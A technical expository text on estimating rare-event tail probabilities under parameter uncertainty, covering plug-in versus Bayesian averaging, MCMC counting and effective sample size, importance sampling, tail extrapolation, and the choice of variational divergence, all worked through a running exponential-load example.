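A variance of 0.81 makes the posterior standard deviation only 10% too small, an error most analysts would accept, but it makes the tail probability 2.7 times too low. This underestimation factor grows with the threshold. With a variance of 0.25, the estimate for values above 10 is about four million times too low. Variational posteriors are often too narrow, for reasons that depend on the divergence and on any independence the approximation assumes.

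### When averaging raises the probability

The direction of these errors follows from Jensen's inequality. If a function $g$ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward, then

$$E[g(\theta)] \ge g(E[\theta]).$$

Let $g(\theta)$ be the probability of the event when the parameter is $\theta$. In the running example $g(\lambda) = e^{-\lambda x}$, which is convex at every rate, so plugging in the posterior mean always gives too low an answer. In the normal example, the tail probability is convex in the unknown mean only below the threshold, but almost all of the posterior lies there when the event is rare.

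The second-order Taylor correction for curvature adds half of $g''$ times the posterior variance to the plug-in estimate. For a load above 20, this adds $\tfrac12 \times 400 \times 0.1 = 20$ times the plug-in value, which raises the estimate to $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$. That is still about 390 times too low, because the correction uses only the curvature at the posterior mean and the probability comes from much lower rates.

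Convexity also explains the effect of a narrow posterior. If we spread a distribution by moving probability away from the centre in both directions while keeping the mean fixed, the average of any convex function rises or stays the same. A larger variance alone does not guarantee this. The variational fit in the running example has the correct mean and slightly too much variance, yet it underestimates the probability of a load above 100.

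Shen, González-Arévalo and Pericchi (2023) prove in *Comparison Between Bayesian and Frequentist Tail Probability Estimates* that convexity is sufficient for the Bayesian estimate to be higher than the maximum-likelihood plug-in estimate once the threshold is extreme enough. In one of their examples, with exponential data and the same prior as the running example, the Bayesian estimate falls like a power of the threshold while the plug-in estimate falls exponentially, so the ratio of the Bayesian estimate to the plug-in estimate grows without limit.

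The theorem is false as stated. The proof applies Jensen's inequality to the posterior mean, then extends the result to the maximum-likelihood estimate by showing that the two plug-in probabilities become arbitrarily close at extreme thresholds. But they become close only because both go to zero. The gap in Jensen's inequality does too, so the argument doesn't establish which estimate is larger. A restricted prior gives a counterexample. Suppose the engineer in the running example knows that the rate is at least 2. The most likely rate in that range is 2, which gives a tail probability of $e^{-2x}$. Every other permitted rate gives a lower probability, so the Bayesian average is below the plug-in estimate at every threshold.

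Shen and colleagues also claim that the tail probability of a normal distribution is jointly convex in its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ when the threshold $a$ is large. This is wrong too. Write $z = (a-\mu)/\sigma$ and let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density. The determinant of the matrix of second derivatives is

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\sigma^4}\left[z(z^3-2z) - (z^2-1)^2\right] = -\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\sigma^4},$$

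which is negative at every threshold, whereas a convex function of two variables never has a negative determinant. Averaging can therefore lower the probability if the posterior mostly trades a higher $\sigma$ against a lower $\mu$. With independent normal data and the conventional prior proportional to $1/\sigma$, the predictive distribution is a Student t, which has a heavier tail than any normal distribution. The Bayesian estimate is then higher at extreme thresholds, but joint convexity isn't the reason.

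Their motivating case is a disaster in Venezuela in December 1999, when more than 410 mm of rain fell in a day, almost three times the previous record, and an estimated 30,000 people died. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, note that simple extreme-value methods had given no particular cause for concern. The table shows return periods (the average number of years between such events) for that amount of rain. Shen and colleagues take the figures from Coles, Pericchi and Sisson (2003), *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling*. The Gumbel model has an exponential tail, and the generalized extreme value (GEV) model adds a shape parameter that allows a heavier one.

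| Model | 1999 data | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | excluded | 17,600,000 years | 2,170,000 years |
| GEV | excluded | 4,280 years | 660 years |
| Gumbel | included | 737,000 years | 233,000 years |
| GEV | included | 302 years | 177 years |

The rows that exclude 1999 are the relevant ones for a forecast made before the disaster. In those rows, averaging over the parameters shortens the return period by a factor of 8 for the Gumbel model and 6.5 for the GEV model. The choice of model matters far more here. Switching from the Gumbel to the GEV model shortens the return period by a factor of more than 3,000, whether one averages or plugs in an estimate.

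### When averaging lowers the probability

Jensen's inequality reverses when the function is concave, meaning that its graph curves downward. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, study a safety-critical system with an unknown probability $q$ of failing each time it has to act. Given $q$, the chance of at least one failure in $t$ independent demands is $1-(1-q)^t$. This is concave in $q$, so plugging in the mean $q^*$ overstates the risk. They prove that

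$$q^* \le P(\text{at least one failure}) \le 1-(1-q^*)^t .$$

The upper limit applies when $q$ is known exactly. The lower limit applies when the system either always fails, with probability $q^*$, or never fails.

Averaging over the uncertainty instead of plugging in the mean can reverse a comparison between two systems. Strigini and Wright describe one system whose failure probability is almost certainly close to $10^{-4}$, which gives it a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 demands. A second system has a mean failure probability of $10^{-2}$, a hundred times higher, but only about a 1% chance of failing at least once, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about whether it is perfect or useless. They regard the plug-in mean as a safe approximation because it is pessimistic, but warn that it can exaggerate risk by orders of magnitude and lead an assessor to reject a safe system.

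Both errors can occur in the same problem. Suppose the engineer in the running example wants the probability that at least one of the next 100,000 loads exceeds 20. There are two tempting shortcuts:

- Plugging in a rate of 1 gives 0.0002.
- Plugging in the posterior predictive probability of $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ for each load, and treating the loads as independent, gives 0.82.

Numerical integration over the posterior gives 0.094. The first shortcut ignores the possibility of a low rate. The second allows for it, but treats each load as if it had its own independently drawn rate, when a single unknown rate governs all of them. If that rate is low, many loads will exceed 20; otherwise, probably none will. An analyst who needs the chance of any failure over a system's lifetime has to average that lifetime probability over the posterior.

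### How often a plug-in threshold fails

A frequentist may object that the Bayesian average depends on a prior and may not match how often failures happen. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, calculate how often failures actually happen when the threshold is set from a small sample. For example, an insurer might use $n$ past losses to choose a level of capital that the next loss should exceed with a small nominal probability $\alpha$.

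For exponential losses, the plug-in threshold is the sample mean times $L = \log(1/\alpha)$. If the true mean is $\theta$ and the sample mean is $\bar X$, the next loss exceeds the threshold with probability $e^{-L\bar X/\theta}$. The ratio $\bar X/\theta$ has a Gamma($n$, $n$) distribution whatever the true mean is. Averaging over repeated samples therefore gives an actual failure frequency of

$$\left(1 + \frac{L}{n}\right)^{-n}.$$

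With $n = 10$ and $L = 20$ this is $3^{-10}$, or $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which equals the posterior predictive probability in the running example. If many engineers each measured ten loads and designed a structure for 20 times the average of those loads, the next load would exceed the design value in 1.7 cases per 100,000, even though each engineer's plug-in estimate would be two in a billion. This result assumes exponential loads but does not require a prior.

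Gerrard and Tsanakas show that the failure frequency doesn't depend on the true parameters for a large class of models, including the normal, lognormal, Pareto and Weibull. With a nominal probability of 0.001 and ten observations, the actual frequency is 0.0052 for exponential losses, 0.0104 for normal losses and 0.0324 for Weibull losses fitted by maximum likelihood. A heavy tail doesn't necessarily raise the failure frequency. One-parameter Pareto losses also give 0.0052, because taking logarithms turns them into exponential losses without changing which ones exceed the threshold.

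The rarer the event, the more data it takes to make the discrepancy small. Expanding the formula for $n$ well above $L$ shows that the actual frequency is about $e^{L^2/(2n)}$ times the nominal one. For a nominal probability of $10^{-9}$ with an exponential model, it takes about 2,250 observations to reduce the discrepancy to 10%.

One remedy is to lower the nominal probability until the actual frequency meets the target. With ten exponential observations and a target of one in a million, the nominal probability has to be $1.1 \times 10^{-13}$, which raises the threshold from 13.8 to 29.8 times the sample mean. Gerrard and Tsanakas consider this impractical for regulators, who would have to set a different nominal probability for every portfolio. They prefer to keep the nominal probability fixed and take the threshold from the Bayesian predictive distribution.

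With a prior proportional to one over the scale parameter, the predictive threshold achieves the target frequency exactly for their class of models, but with other priors it doesn't. For exponential data with $n = 10$ and a target of one in a million, a prior that is flat in the rate would give an actual frequency of 3.5 in a million. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, apply the same idea to weather, using priors to correct return periods that recent climate studies estimated by maximum likelihood.

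One can also average without a prior. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) replaces the posterior with another distribution over the parameters, such as a bootstrap distribution obtained by refitting the model to resampled or simulated data. The resulting prediction intervals have correct coverage in the limit of large samples. According to *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020), however, the general theory behind such distributions is still incomplete for models with several parameters. Correct coverage in the limit is also weak evidence of a small relative error at a probability of one in a million when data are scarce.

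*Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty with application to ocean storm* (2015) simulated 50-year records with about ten observations a year and predicted the largest value over the next 100 to 100,000 years. Plug-in predictions were too concentrated and underestimated large values. Bayesian predictive distributions, which average over uncertain parameters, did much better.

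But a predictive probability that is right on average over many data sets can be far from the truth for one of them. *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* (2009) fitted a model to data whose true parameters were known. The predictive distribution put the loss with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded at 1,805, when the true value was 824. In the running example, the engineer can't tell from ten loads whether the rate really is 1, but if it is, the plug-in estimate is exactly right and the Bayesian answer is 8,200 times too high.

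An alternative to averaging is to report an upper limit on the event's probability. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) considers this for loss quantiles but objects that a 95% limit may not be strict enough for a quantile as extreme as 99.9%. The running example supports this objection. The 95% posterior upper limit on the probability of a load above 20 is $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$, which is close to the average. For a load above 100, the limit is $2.7 \times 10^{-24}$, about $10^{13}$ times lower than the average, because nearly all of the average comes from rates in the remaining 5% of the posterior.

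### Whether errors in the model matter more

Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, argue that the variational approximation does little harm to predictions because the error from using a wrong model is larger. They measure how far the exact predictive distribution is from the variational one and from the true distribution of the data. They prove under regularity conditions that, if the model is wrong, the ratio of the first distance to the second goes to zero as the data set grows. Both posteriors concentrate on the same parameter value, so the variational error vanishes and the model error remains. They conclude that anyone interested in prediction should work on the model instead of correcting the approximation.

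The theorem measures both errors in total variation, which does not control the relative error of a small probability. For any fixed event that has positive probability at the limiting parameter value, the relative error still goes to zero as the amount of data grows. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed to make the relative error small, and the exponential example suggests that rarer events require more.

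Wang and Blei's simulations don't test the tails either. They fitted two deliberately wrong models, one for counts and one for text, and compared variational inference with a form of MCMC. Predictive accuracy was similar, but they measured it by the log likelihood of test data, which depends mostly on ordinary observations. In the running example, replacing the full posterior with the narrow Gamma(40, 40) underestimates the probability of a load above 20 by a factor of 187, but it lowers the expected log likelihood by only 0.006 per load, and the total variation distance between the two predictive distributions is 0.02.

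Model error can still be the larger problem in the tail, as it was for the Venezuelan rainfall. Wang and Blei's theorem can't establish this for a particular rare event. Fixing the model also doesn't remove the approximation error. If the true loads are exponential, the model in the running example is correct, and all of the error comes from how the rate is treated.

Some accuracy checks do cover the tail. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) points out that prediction intervals can have good coverage overall but be untrustworthy for extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes checking separately whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast and whether the amounts by which they exceed it follow the forecast distribution. Both checks need a reasonable number of exceedances. For an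 event with a probability of one in a million, even ten exceedances would take about ten million forecasts.

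## Counting rare events in Markov chain Monte Carlo draws

The posterior average that should replace a plug-in estimate rarely has a closed form, so most analysts estimate it from MCMC draws. The simplest method is counting. If the event concerns a parameter, the estimate is the share of posterior draws in which it occurs. If the event concerns a future observation, the analyst simulates one observation from each draw and uses the share of simulated observations in which it occurs. As with any plain sampling, a run of ordinary length usually contains no instance of a rare event. Averaging the event's conditional probability given each draw takes no more computation than counting and can estimate somewhat smaller probabilities.

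### How many draws a count needs

Suppose the event has probability $p$ and the $N$ draws are independent. The number of occurrences has mean $Np$ and variance $Np(1-p)$. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative standard error of the estimate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} .$$

The precision depends only on $Np$, the expected number of occurrences. A relative standard error of 10% takes 100 expected occurrences, which means $100/p$ draws. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, note that this accuracy doesn't depend on the number of uncertain quantities or the shape of the event, which makes counting very robust. The drawback is that counting needs many draws when $p$ is small. *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025) calculates that getting within 5% of a probability of $10^{-9}$ with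 95% confidence takes 1.54 trillion draws.

In the running example, a load above 20 has probability $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$. The expected number of such loads among 10,000 simulated loads is 0.17, and the chance of seeing none is 84%. Seeing one would give an estimate of $10^{-4}$, about six times the true value, so no possible count comes close to the right answer. *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) has the same problem when it converts posterior probabilities to normal scores. With 10,000 draws, the smallest non-zero probability is 0.0001, and a count of zero gives an infinite score. To estimate the probability of a load above 20 to within 10%, the engineer would need 5.9 million independent draws, and for a load above 100, 2.6 trillion.

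Reporting an extreme quantile instead of a probability has the same problem. *bayesics* (2026), which describes an R package, warns that estimating a tail quantile takes many more posterior draws than estimating the posterior mean to the same margin of error. If the posterior is normal, direct calculation shows that the 2.5% quantile needs 7 times as many draws as the mean, and the one-in-a-million quantile about 41,000 times as many.

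### What zero occurrences support

A count of zero gives an upper limit on the event's probability $p$. The chance of no occurrences in $N$ independent draws is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-Np}$. This falls to 5% when $Np = 3.0$, so the 95% upper limit on $p$ is about $3/N$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is $4.6/N$ for 99% confidence and $6.9/N$ for 99.9%.

If the event never occurs in 10,000 draws, the upper limit on its probability is $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million draws without an occurrence, which may not happen even if the true probability is below one in a million. If the true probability is one in two million, three million draws will contain at least one occurrence 78% of the time.

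Beck and Zuev also give a Bayesian version with a uniform prior on $p$. After $k$ occurrences, the distribution of $p$ is Beta$(k+1, N-k+1)$. For $k = 0$ its 95% upper limit is again about $3/N$, and its mean is $1/(N+2)$. Zero occurrences limit how large $p$ can be but carry almost no information about how small it is, so the mean comes mostly from the prior and is not a good estimate of a rare event's probability. A uniform prior gives only a one-in-a-million chance that $p$ is below one in a million. With a prior proportional to $1/p$, which favours no particular order of magnitude, a count of zero doesn't produce a proper posterior.

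The rule of three comes from medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient suffered a particular harm. The guide also advises reviewers to check how thorough the methods for detecting that harm were. Similarly, an analyst using MCMC should check whether the chain could have reached the event at all. The limit of $3/N$ assumes independent draws from the posterior. MCMC draws are dependent, and their distribution only approaches the posterior, so a total variation error much larger than $p$ may remain.

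### Dependent draws

Successive draws from a chain tend to be similar, so they carry less information than independent draws. Effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, define it for a single chain as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \rho_t},$$

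where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between values $t$ steps apart. Ignoring these correlations makes standard errors too small. In a simulation in *Overlap, Not Moments* (2026) with a correlation of 0.9 between successive draws, intervals calculated as if the draws were independent contained the true value only 67% of the time.

A chain's effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. For a rare event, it should be computed from the indicator, which is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Software often reports the effective sample size for the mean, which can be too high or too low for the indicator. In a normal chain where each draw is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise, the effective sample size for the mean is $N/19$. For the indicator of an upper-tail event with probability $7.1 \times 10^{-6}$, it is a little under half of $N$, because the chain leaves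 the far tail within a few steps.

Simulated observations are even less dependent, since each one adds its own randomness. In the running example, the uncertain rate accounts for 0.6% of the variance of the indicator for a load above 20. Even if the rates have an effective sample size of $N/19$, the indicator has an effective sample size of about 90% of $N$.

The dangerous case is a chain that rarely enters the event's region but stays there for a long time. One can treat the indicator as a two-state chain, as *Overlap, Not Moments* does for visits to the region where two distributions overlap. Let $m$ be the average length of a visit, in draws. If the event is rare, the correlation at lag $t$ is about $(1 - 1/m)^t$, and summing these gives

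$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{2m-1} .$$

With visits of 50 draws on average, 10% precision takes about 9,900$/p$ draws instead of $100/p$.

The rule of three also changes. Visits begin at a rate of about $p/m$ per draw, so the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-Np/m}$ and the 95% upper limit becomes $3m/N$. In extreme value theory, $1/m$ corresponds to the extremal index, which *Clustering indices and decay of correlations in non-Markovian models* (2018) describes as the reciprocal of the mean cluster size. An analyst who has seen no occurrences can't measure $m$ for the event itself, but can measure it at less extreme thresholds and hope that it changes little further out.

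That hope can fail badly. Suppose the engineer in the running example uses the variational fit to generate proposals for a Metropolis sampler, a common type of MCMC. At each step the sampler draws a proposed rate from the fit and computes the ratio of the posterior density to the fitted density at that rate. It accepts the proposal with a probability that depends on how this ratio compares with the ratio at the current rate. The fit is good, so the sampler accepts at least 87% of proposals and the draws are nearly independent for most purposes.

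At a rate of 0.1, however, the density ratio is about 84,000, so a chain that got there would stay for about 84,000 draws on average. It would almost never get there, because the fit proposes a rate below 0.1 only about once in 1.9 trillion draws. The true posterior probability of a rate below 0.1 is $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$. A run of 100 million draws would almost certainly contain no such rates, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which is too low by a factor of nearly four.

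### What tail effective sample size covers

Vehtari and colleagues propose a diagnostic called tail effective sample size. They calculate the effective sample size for the indicator that a draw falls below the 5% quantile, do the same for the 95% quantile, and report the smaller of the two. They recommend at least four chains and an effective sample size above 400.

This catches failures that older checks miss. In one simulation, one of four chains had only a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional convergence statistic did not detect the difference. Another experiment used four chains of 1,000 draws to sample 50 variables with very heavy (Cauchy) tails, and one variable had a tail effective sample size of 34. Rewriting each variable as a normal variable divided by the square root of a gamma variable gives the same distribution but makes it much easier to sample. With this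 change, the smallest effective sample size for the centre of the distribution was 2,848, and sampling in the tails was also efficient. Rewriting a model in this way is worth trying before running a chain for longer.

But the diagnostic does not go beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles. In the Metropolis example, the density ratio at both quantiles is within about 6% of 1, so the tail effective sample size would look excellent. The recommended minimum of 400 is also far too small for rare events. Even for an event with probability 0.05, it gives a relative standard error of 22%. For an event with probability $10^{-6}$, a relative standard error of 10% requires an effective sample size of 100 million for that event's indicator.

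When a chain visits the event often enough, batch means give a usable standard error. The analyst cuts the run into long blocks, calculates the share of draws in each block that fall in the event, and estimates the standard error from the variation in those shares. *The Snake Algorithm* (2026) uses this method for a chain over tables of zeros and ones with fixed row and column totals. About 147 of 400,000 draws fell in the tail of interest, for an estimated probability of about $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$. With independent draws the relative standard error would be 8%, and the paper uses blocks of 1,000 draws to allow for dependence.

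### Averaging conditional probabilities

For a future event, simulating the observation adds noise that the analyst can avoid. Instead of simulating a load from each posterior draw and recording a 0 or a 1, one can average the exact probabilities $e^{-\lambda x}$ of a load above $x$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} e^{-\lambda_s x} .$$

This has the same mean as the count and always has a lower variance, even when the rates come from a dependent chain, because the count's variance equals the average's variance plus the noise from simulating the loads. With independent draws from the posterior, the squared relative standard error is

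$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\left(\frac{(10+x)^2}{10\,(10+2x)}\right)^{10} - 1\right].$$

| | Load above 20 | Load above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Relative standard error of the count, 10,000 draws | 2.4 | 1,600 |
| Relative standard error of the average, 10,000 draws | 0.19 | 63.5 |
| Draws for 10% precision, counting | 5.9 million | 2.6 trillion |
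| Draws for 10% precision, averaging | 36,000 | 4.0 billion |

For a load above 20, averaging reduces the standard error from a useless level to 19% of the true value. For a load above 100, the standard error is still 63.5 times the true value. Averaging reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of $((10+2x)/(10+x))^{10}$, which never exceeds 1,024 however rare the event is. Dependence between draws also matters more than it did for the count, because averaging removes the independent noise that weakened its effect.

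Averaging helps most when the event is rare because of randomness that the analyst integrates out exactly. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) cites a conditional estimator by Asmussen and Kroese, for certain heavy-tailed distributions, whose relative error goes to zero as the event gets rarer. In the running example, the chain still has to reach, by chance, the very low rates that produce the largest loads. Averaging does nothing for an event that depends only on the rate, because the event's probability given the rate is always 0 or 1. In models with several parameters, it may still help if the distribution of one parameter given the others has a known form.

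### Why the average usually comes out too low

The average is unbiased, but it can be much more likely to be too low than too high. For a load above 100, direct calculation shows that an average over 10,000 independent draws falls below the true probability about 96% of the time, and that the median estimate is nearly 400 times too low. The other 4% of runs contain an unusually low rate and can give estimates that are far too high, which balance the low estimates in the mean.

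The lowest of 10,000 rates is typically about 0.21. Rates above 0.21 contribute only 0.08% of the probability of a load above 100, so a typical run misses nearly all of that probability. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse this effect for importance sampling, which draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to represent another. They show that when the sample is too small, the estimator effectively estimates the probability of a smaller event contained in the event of interest.

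*The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that in many large problems the number of draws required is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the one sampled. The result applies loosely here because weighting the posterior by $e^{-\lambda x}$ gives, after normalization, the distribution of the rate given that the load exceeded $x$. The divergence from that distribution to the posterior is 4.3 for a load above 20, which gives about 75 draws, and 14.9 for a load above 100, which gives about 2.9 million. With that many draws, the estimates only start to have the right order of magnitude, and 10% precision takes many more.

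The estimated standard error doesn't reveal the problem. Choi and Glynn warn that the sample variance can look well behaved while the estimate is far too low. For an average of independent non-negative values, the usual estimate of the relative standard error can never exceed 100%. An engineer estimating the probability of a load above 100 would therefore see a relative standard error of at most 100%, when the true figure is 6,350%.

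The diagnostic $\hat{k}$, whose usual limit is 0.7, gives a better warning. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) estimates it as the shape of a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the largest weights, 300 of them for 10,000 draws. For a load above 100, the tail of the values $e^{-100\lambda}$ has a shape above 2 throughout the range of the 300 largest, so the check would reject the average. But the check can be too strict: for a load above 20, the shape ranges from about 1.5 down to 0.4, and the check might well reject an average that is accurate to 19%.

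### Extrapolating beyond the draws

Steering the sampler toward the event, as splitting and subset simulation do, requires new simulations. An analyst who has only the existing draws can try to extrapolate from their tail. Vehtari and colleagues suggest extreme value models for very extreme quantiles. The usual approach takes the draws above a high threshold $u$ and models the excess with a generalized Pareto distribution:

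$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma},$$

where $\sigma$ is a scale and $\gamma$ is the shape. The tail is exponential when $\gamma = 0$, heavier when $\gamma$ is positive, and ends at a finite point when $\gamma$ is negative. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) states the assumption behind this: as the threshold rises, the distribution of the rescaled excess must converge to the generalized Pareto form. Most textbook distributions satisfy it. But it guarantees nothing about the accuracy at any particular threshold.

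In the running example, the predictive distribution of a load is exactly generalized Pareto with shape 0.1, so the only error is estimation error. Suppose the engineer fits the model by maximum likelihood to the largest 500 of 10,000 independent simulated loads. The shape estimate then has a standard error of about 0.05. The results below are for shape estimates one standard error too low and one too high, with the scale estimate shifted as it typically would be.

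| Event | Shape 0.05 | True value (shape 0.1) | Shape 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load above 20 | $5.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Load above 100 | $6 \times 10^{-15}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |

For a load above 20, extrapolation gives roughly the right order of magnitude even though the draws probably contain no such load, but averaging conditional probabilities is more accurate. For a load above 100, an ordinary error in the shape changes the estimate by a factor of several thousand in one direction or almost a hundred in the other, so an extrapolated probability is hard to interpret without an uncertainty interval. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from evaluation queries to the much larger number of queries in deployment, and lists uncertainty estimates and tests of the fit among possible improvements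 to its method.

Assuming a generalized Pareto tail causes an error for events about the rate, even with unlimited draws. The Gamma posterior has a limiting shape of zero, but at reachable thresholds its tail looks shorter than that limit implies. A generalized Pareto distribution that matches the mean and variance of the excess over the 95% quantile has a shape of about $-0.07$. It puts the probability of a rate above 3 at $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$, less than half the true value. It also has an upper limit at a rate of about 4.5, so it gives a rate above 5 zero probability, while the true probability is $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$.

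## Choosing the divergence for a variational fit

When a chain would need billions of draws, an analyst may turn to variational inference, because a fitted distribution with a known formula gives a tail probability at any threshold. The accuracy of that estimate depends partly on the divergence the fit minimises. Reverse KL, the usual choice, barely penalises a fit for missing a rare event. Other divergences penalise this more, but they don't make every tail estimate conservative, and they are hard to minimise in models with many parameters.

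### The cost of losing an event

Suppose an event has posterior probability $\varepsilon$, and an approximation $q$ deletes it. Outside the event $q$ equals the posterior density $p$ divided by $1-\varepsilon$, and inside it $q$ is zero. The ratio $q/p$ is then constant wherever $q$ has any mass, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = -\log(1-\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon .$$

Deleting a one-in-100,000 event raises the reverse KL divergence by 0.00001 nats (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural). The variational fit in the running example has a reverse KL divergence of 0.0083 nats, about 830 times as much. Sampling noise would also hide the difference, because estimating the objective for that fit with a standard error of 0.00001 would take about 170 million draws.

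The forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is infinite if the approximation $q$ gives zero probability to an event that is possible under the posterior $p$. But a normal approximation never gives an event a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty for underestimating the event's probability matters more. The table shows this penalty for an event of posterior probability $10^{-5}$ when the approximation is otherwise perfect. The chi-squared divergence is the average of $(p/q)^2$ under $q$, minus one.

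| Probability under the approximation | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.000007 | 0.000014 | 0.00008 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.000010 | 0.00006 | 0.010 |
| $10^{-11}$ | 0.000010 | 0.00013 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.000010 | infinite | infinite |

Forward KL grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the approximation underestimates the event's probability. An approximation that makes this event a million times too rare still has a forward KL of about 0.0001. The chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to the factor, so it is the only one of the three that becomes large while the approximation still gives the event a nonzero probability.

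### Mass-covering objectives

A mass-covering divergence heavily penalises an approximation for giving too little probability where the posterior has some. Forward KL is the best-known example. If the approximating family is the normal distributions, the forward KL fit has exactly the posterior's mean and covariance. For a normal posterior with variance $v^*$ and a normal fit with the same mean and variance $v$, *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) gives the divergence as

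$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \tfrac12\left[\frac{v^*}{v} + \log\frac{v}{v^*} - 1\right].$$

Forward KL is 0.153 when the fitted variance is half the correct value and 0.097 when it is twice the correct value. Reverse KL swaps these two numbers, so it is lower for the narrow fit. Both divergences are smallest at the correct variance, and the difference between them matters only when the variational family cannot match the posterior.

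The alpha divergences include both KL divergences and chi-squared:

$$D_\alpha(p\|q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(E_q\left[\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\alpha}\right] - 1\right).$$

The alpha divergence tends to reverse KL as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and to forward KL as $\alpha$ goes to 1. At $\alpha = 2$ it equals half the chi-squared divergence. For positive orders other than 1, the Rényi divergence from posterior to approximation is an increasing function of the alpha divergence of the same order, so the same approximation minimises both.

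Papers differ in how they number the orders. Li and Turner (2016), in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference*, put the approximation as the first argument, which reverses the scale. In that convention, *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression* (2025) classifies orders below 1 as mass-covering. This label overstates how well they cover rare events, because the divergence for the deleted event is $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ at every positive order, the same as for reverse KL.

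The chi-squared objective comes from Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization*. They minimise the $\chi$ upper bound (CUBO), which at order 2 is

$$\mathrm{CUBO}_2 = \tfrac12 \log E_q\left[\left(\frac{p(\theta, z)}{q(\theta)}\right)^2\right] = \log p(z) + \tfrac12\log\left(1+\chi^2(p\|q)\right),$$

where $p(\theta,z)$ is the prior times the likelihood and $p(z)$ is the posterior's normalising constant. Since $p(z)$ doesn't depend on the approximation, minimising the CUBO minimises the chi-squared divergence.

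An optimiser needs the gradient of the chosen objective, which it estimates from draws. Wang, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*, derive a formula that covers all of these cases. Let $x$ be a draw from the approximation, written as a function of its parameters $\phi$ and some fixed random noise, and let $w = p(x)/q(x)$. Then

$$\nabla_\phi D = -E\left[\gamma(w)\, \nabla_\phi x\, \nabla_x \log w\right].$$

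Each draw pushes the approximation toward places where the ratio of the posterior density to the approximating density is higher, with weight $\gamma(w)$. This weight is 1 for reverse KL, $w$ for forward KL, and $w^\alpha$ for the alpha divergence of order $\alpha$. The posterior's normalising constant is unknown, so many algorithms divide the weights by their sum, which biases the gradient estimate.

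The objectives also differ in what their final values certify.

| Objective | Usual source of the gradient | What the final value gives |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Draws from the approximation, equally weighted | The ELBO, a lower bound on $\log p(z)$ |
| Rényi, orders between 0 and 1 | Weighted draws from the approximation | A lower bound at least as tight as the ELBO |
| Forward KL | Weighted draws, or MCMC draws from the posterior | No bound on $\log p(z)$ |
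| Chi-squared | Draws weighted by the square of the ratio | The CUBO, an upper bound on $\log p(z)$ |

A lower bound alone gives no guarantee about the tail, because its distance from the true constant is unknown. Adding the CUBO gives an upper bound on a tail probability through the Rényi inequality for events. In practice the analyst has only an estimate of the CUBO, computed as the logarithm of a sample average. Dieng and colleagues point out that this estimate is too low on average, so it may not be an upper bound. They optimise the exponential of the CUBO, which they can estimate without bias. Even an unbiased estimate can fall below the true value, and with heavy-tailed weights it usually will.

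### What forward KL changes in the running example

The forward KL normal fit to the log rate has mean $-0.0508$ and variance 0.1052, exactly matching the posterior mean and variance. The fitted tail probabilities below come from the same formula as before.

| Quantity | Exact | Reverse KL fit | Forward KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the log rate | 0.1052 | 0.1000 | 0.1052 |
| P(next load above 20) | $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
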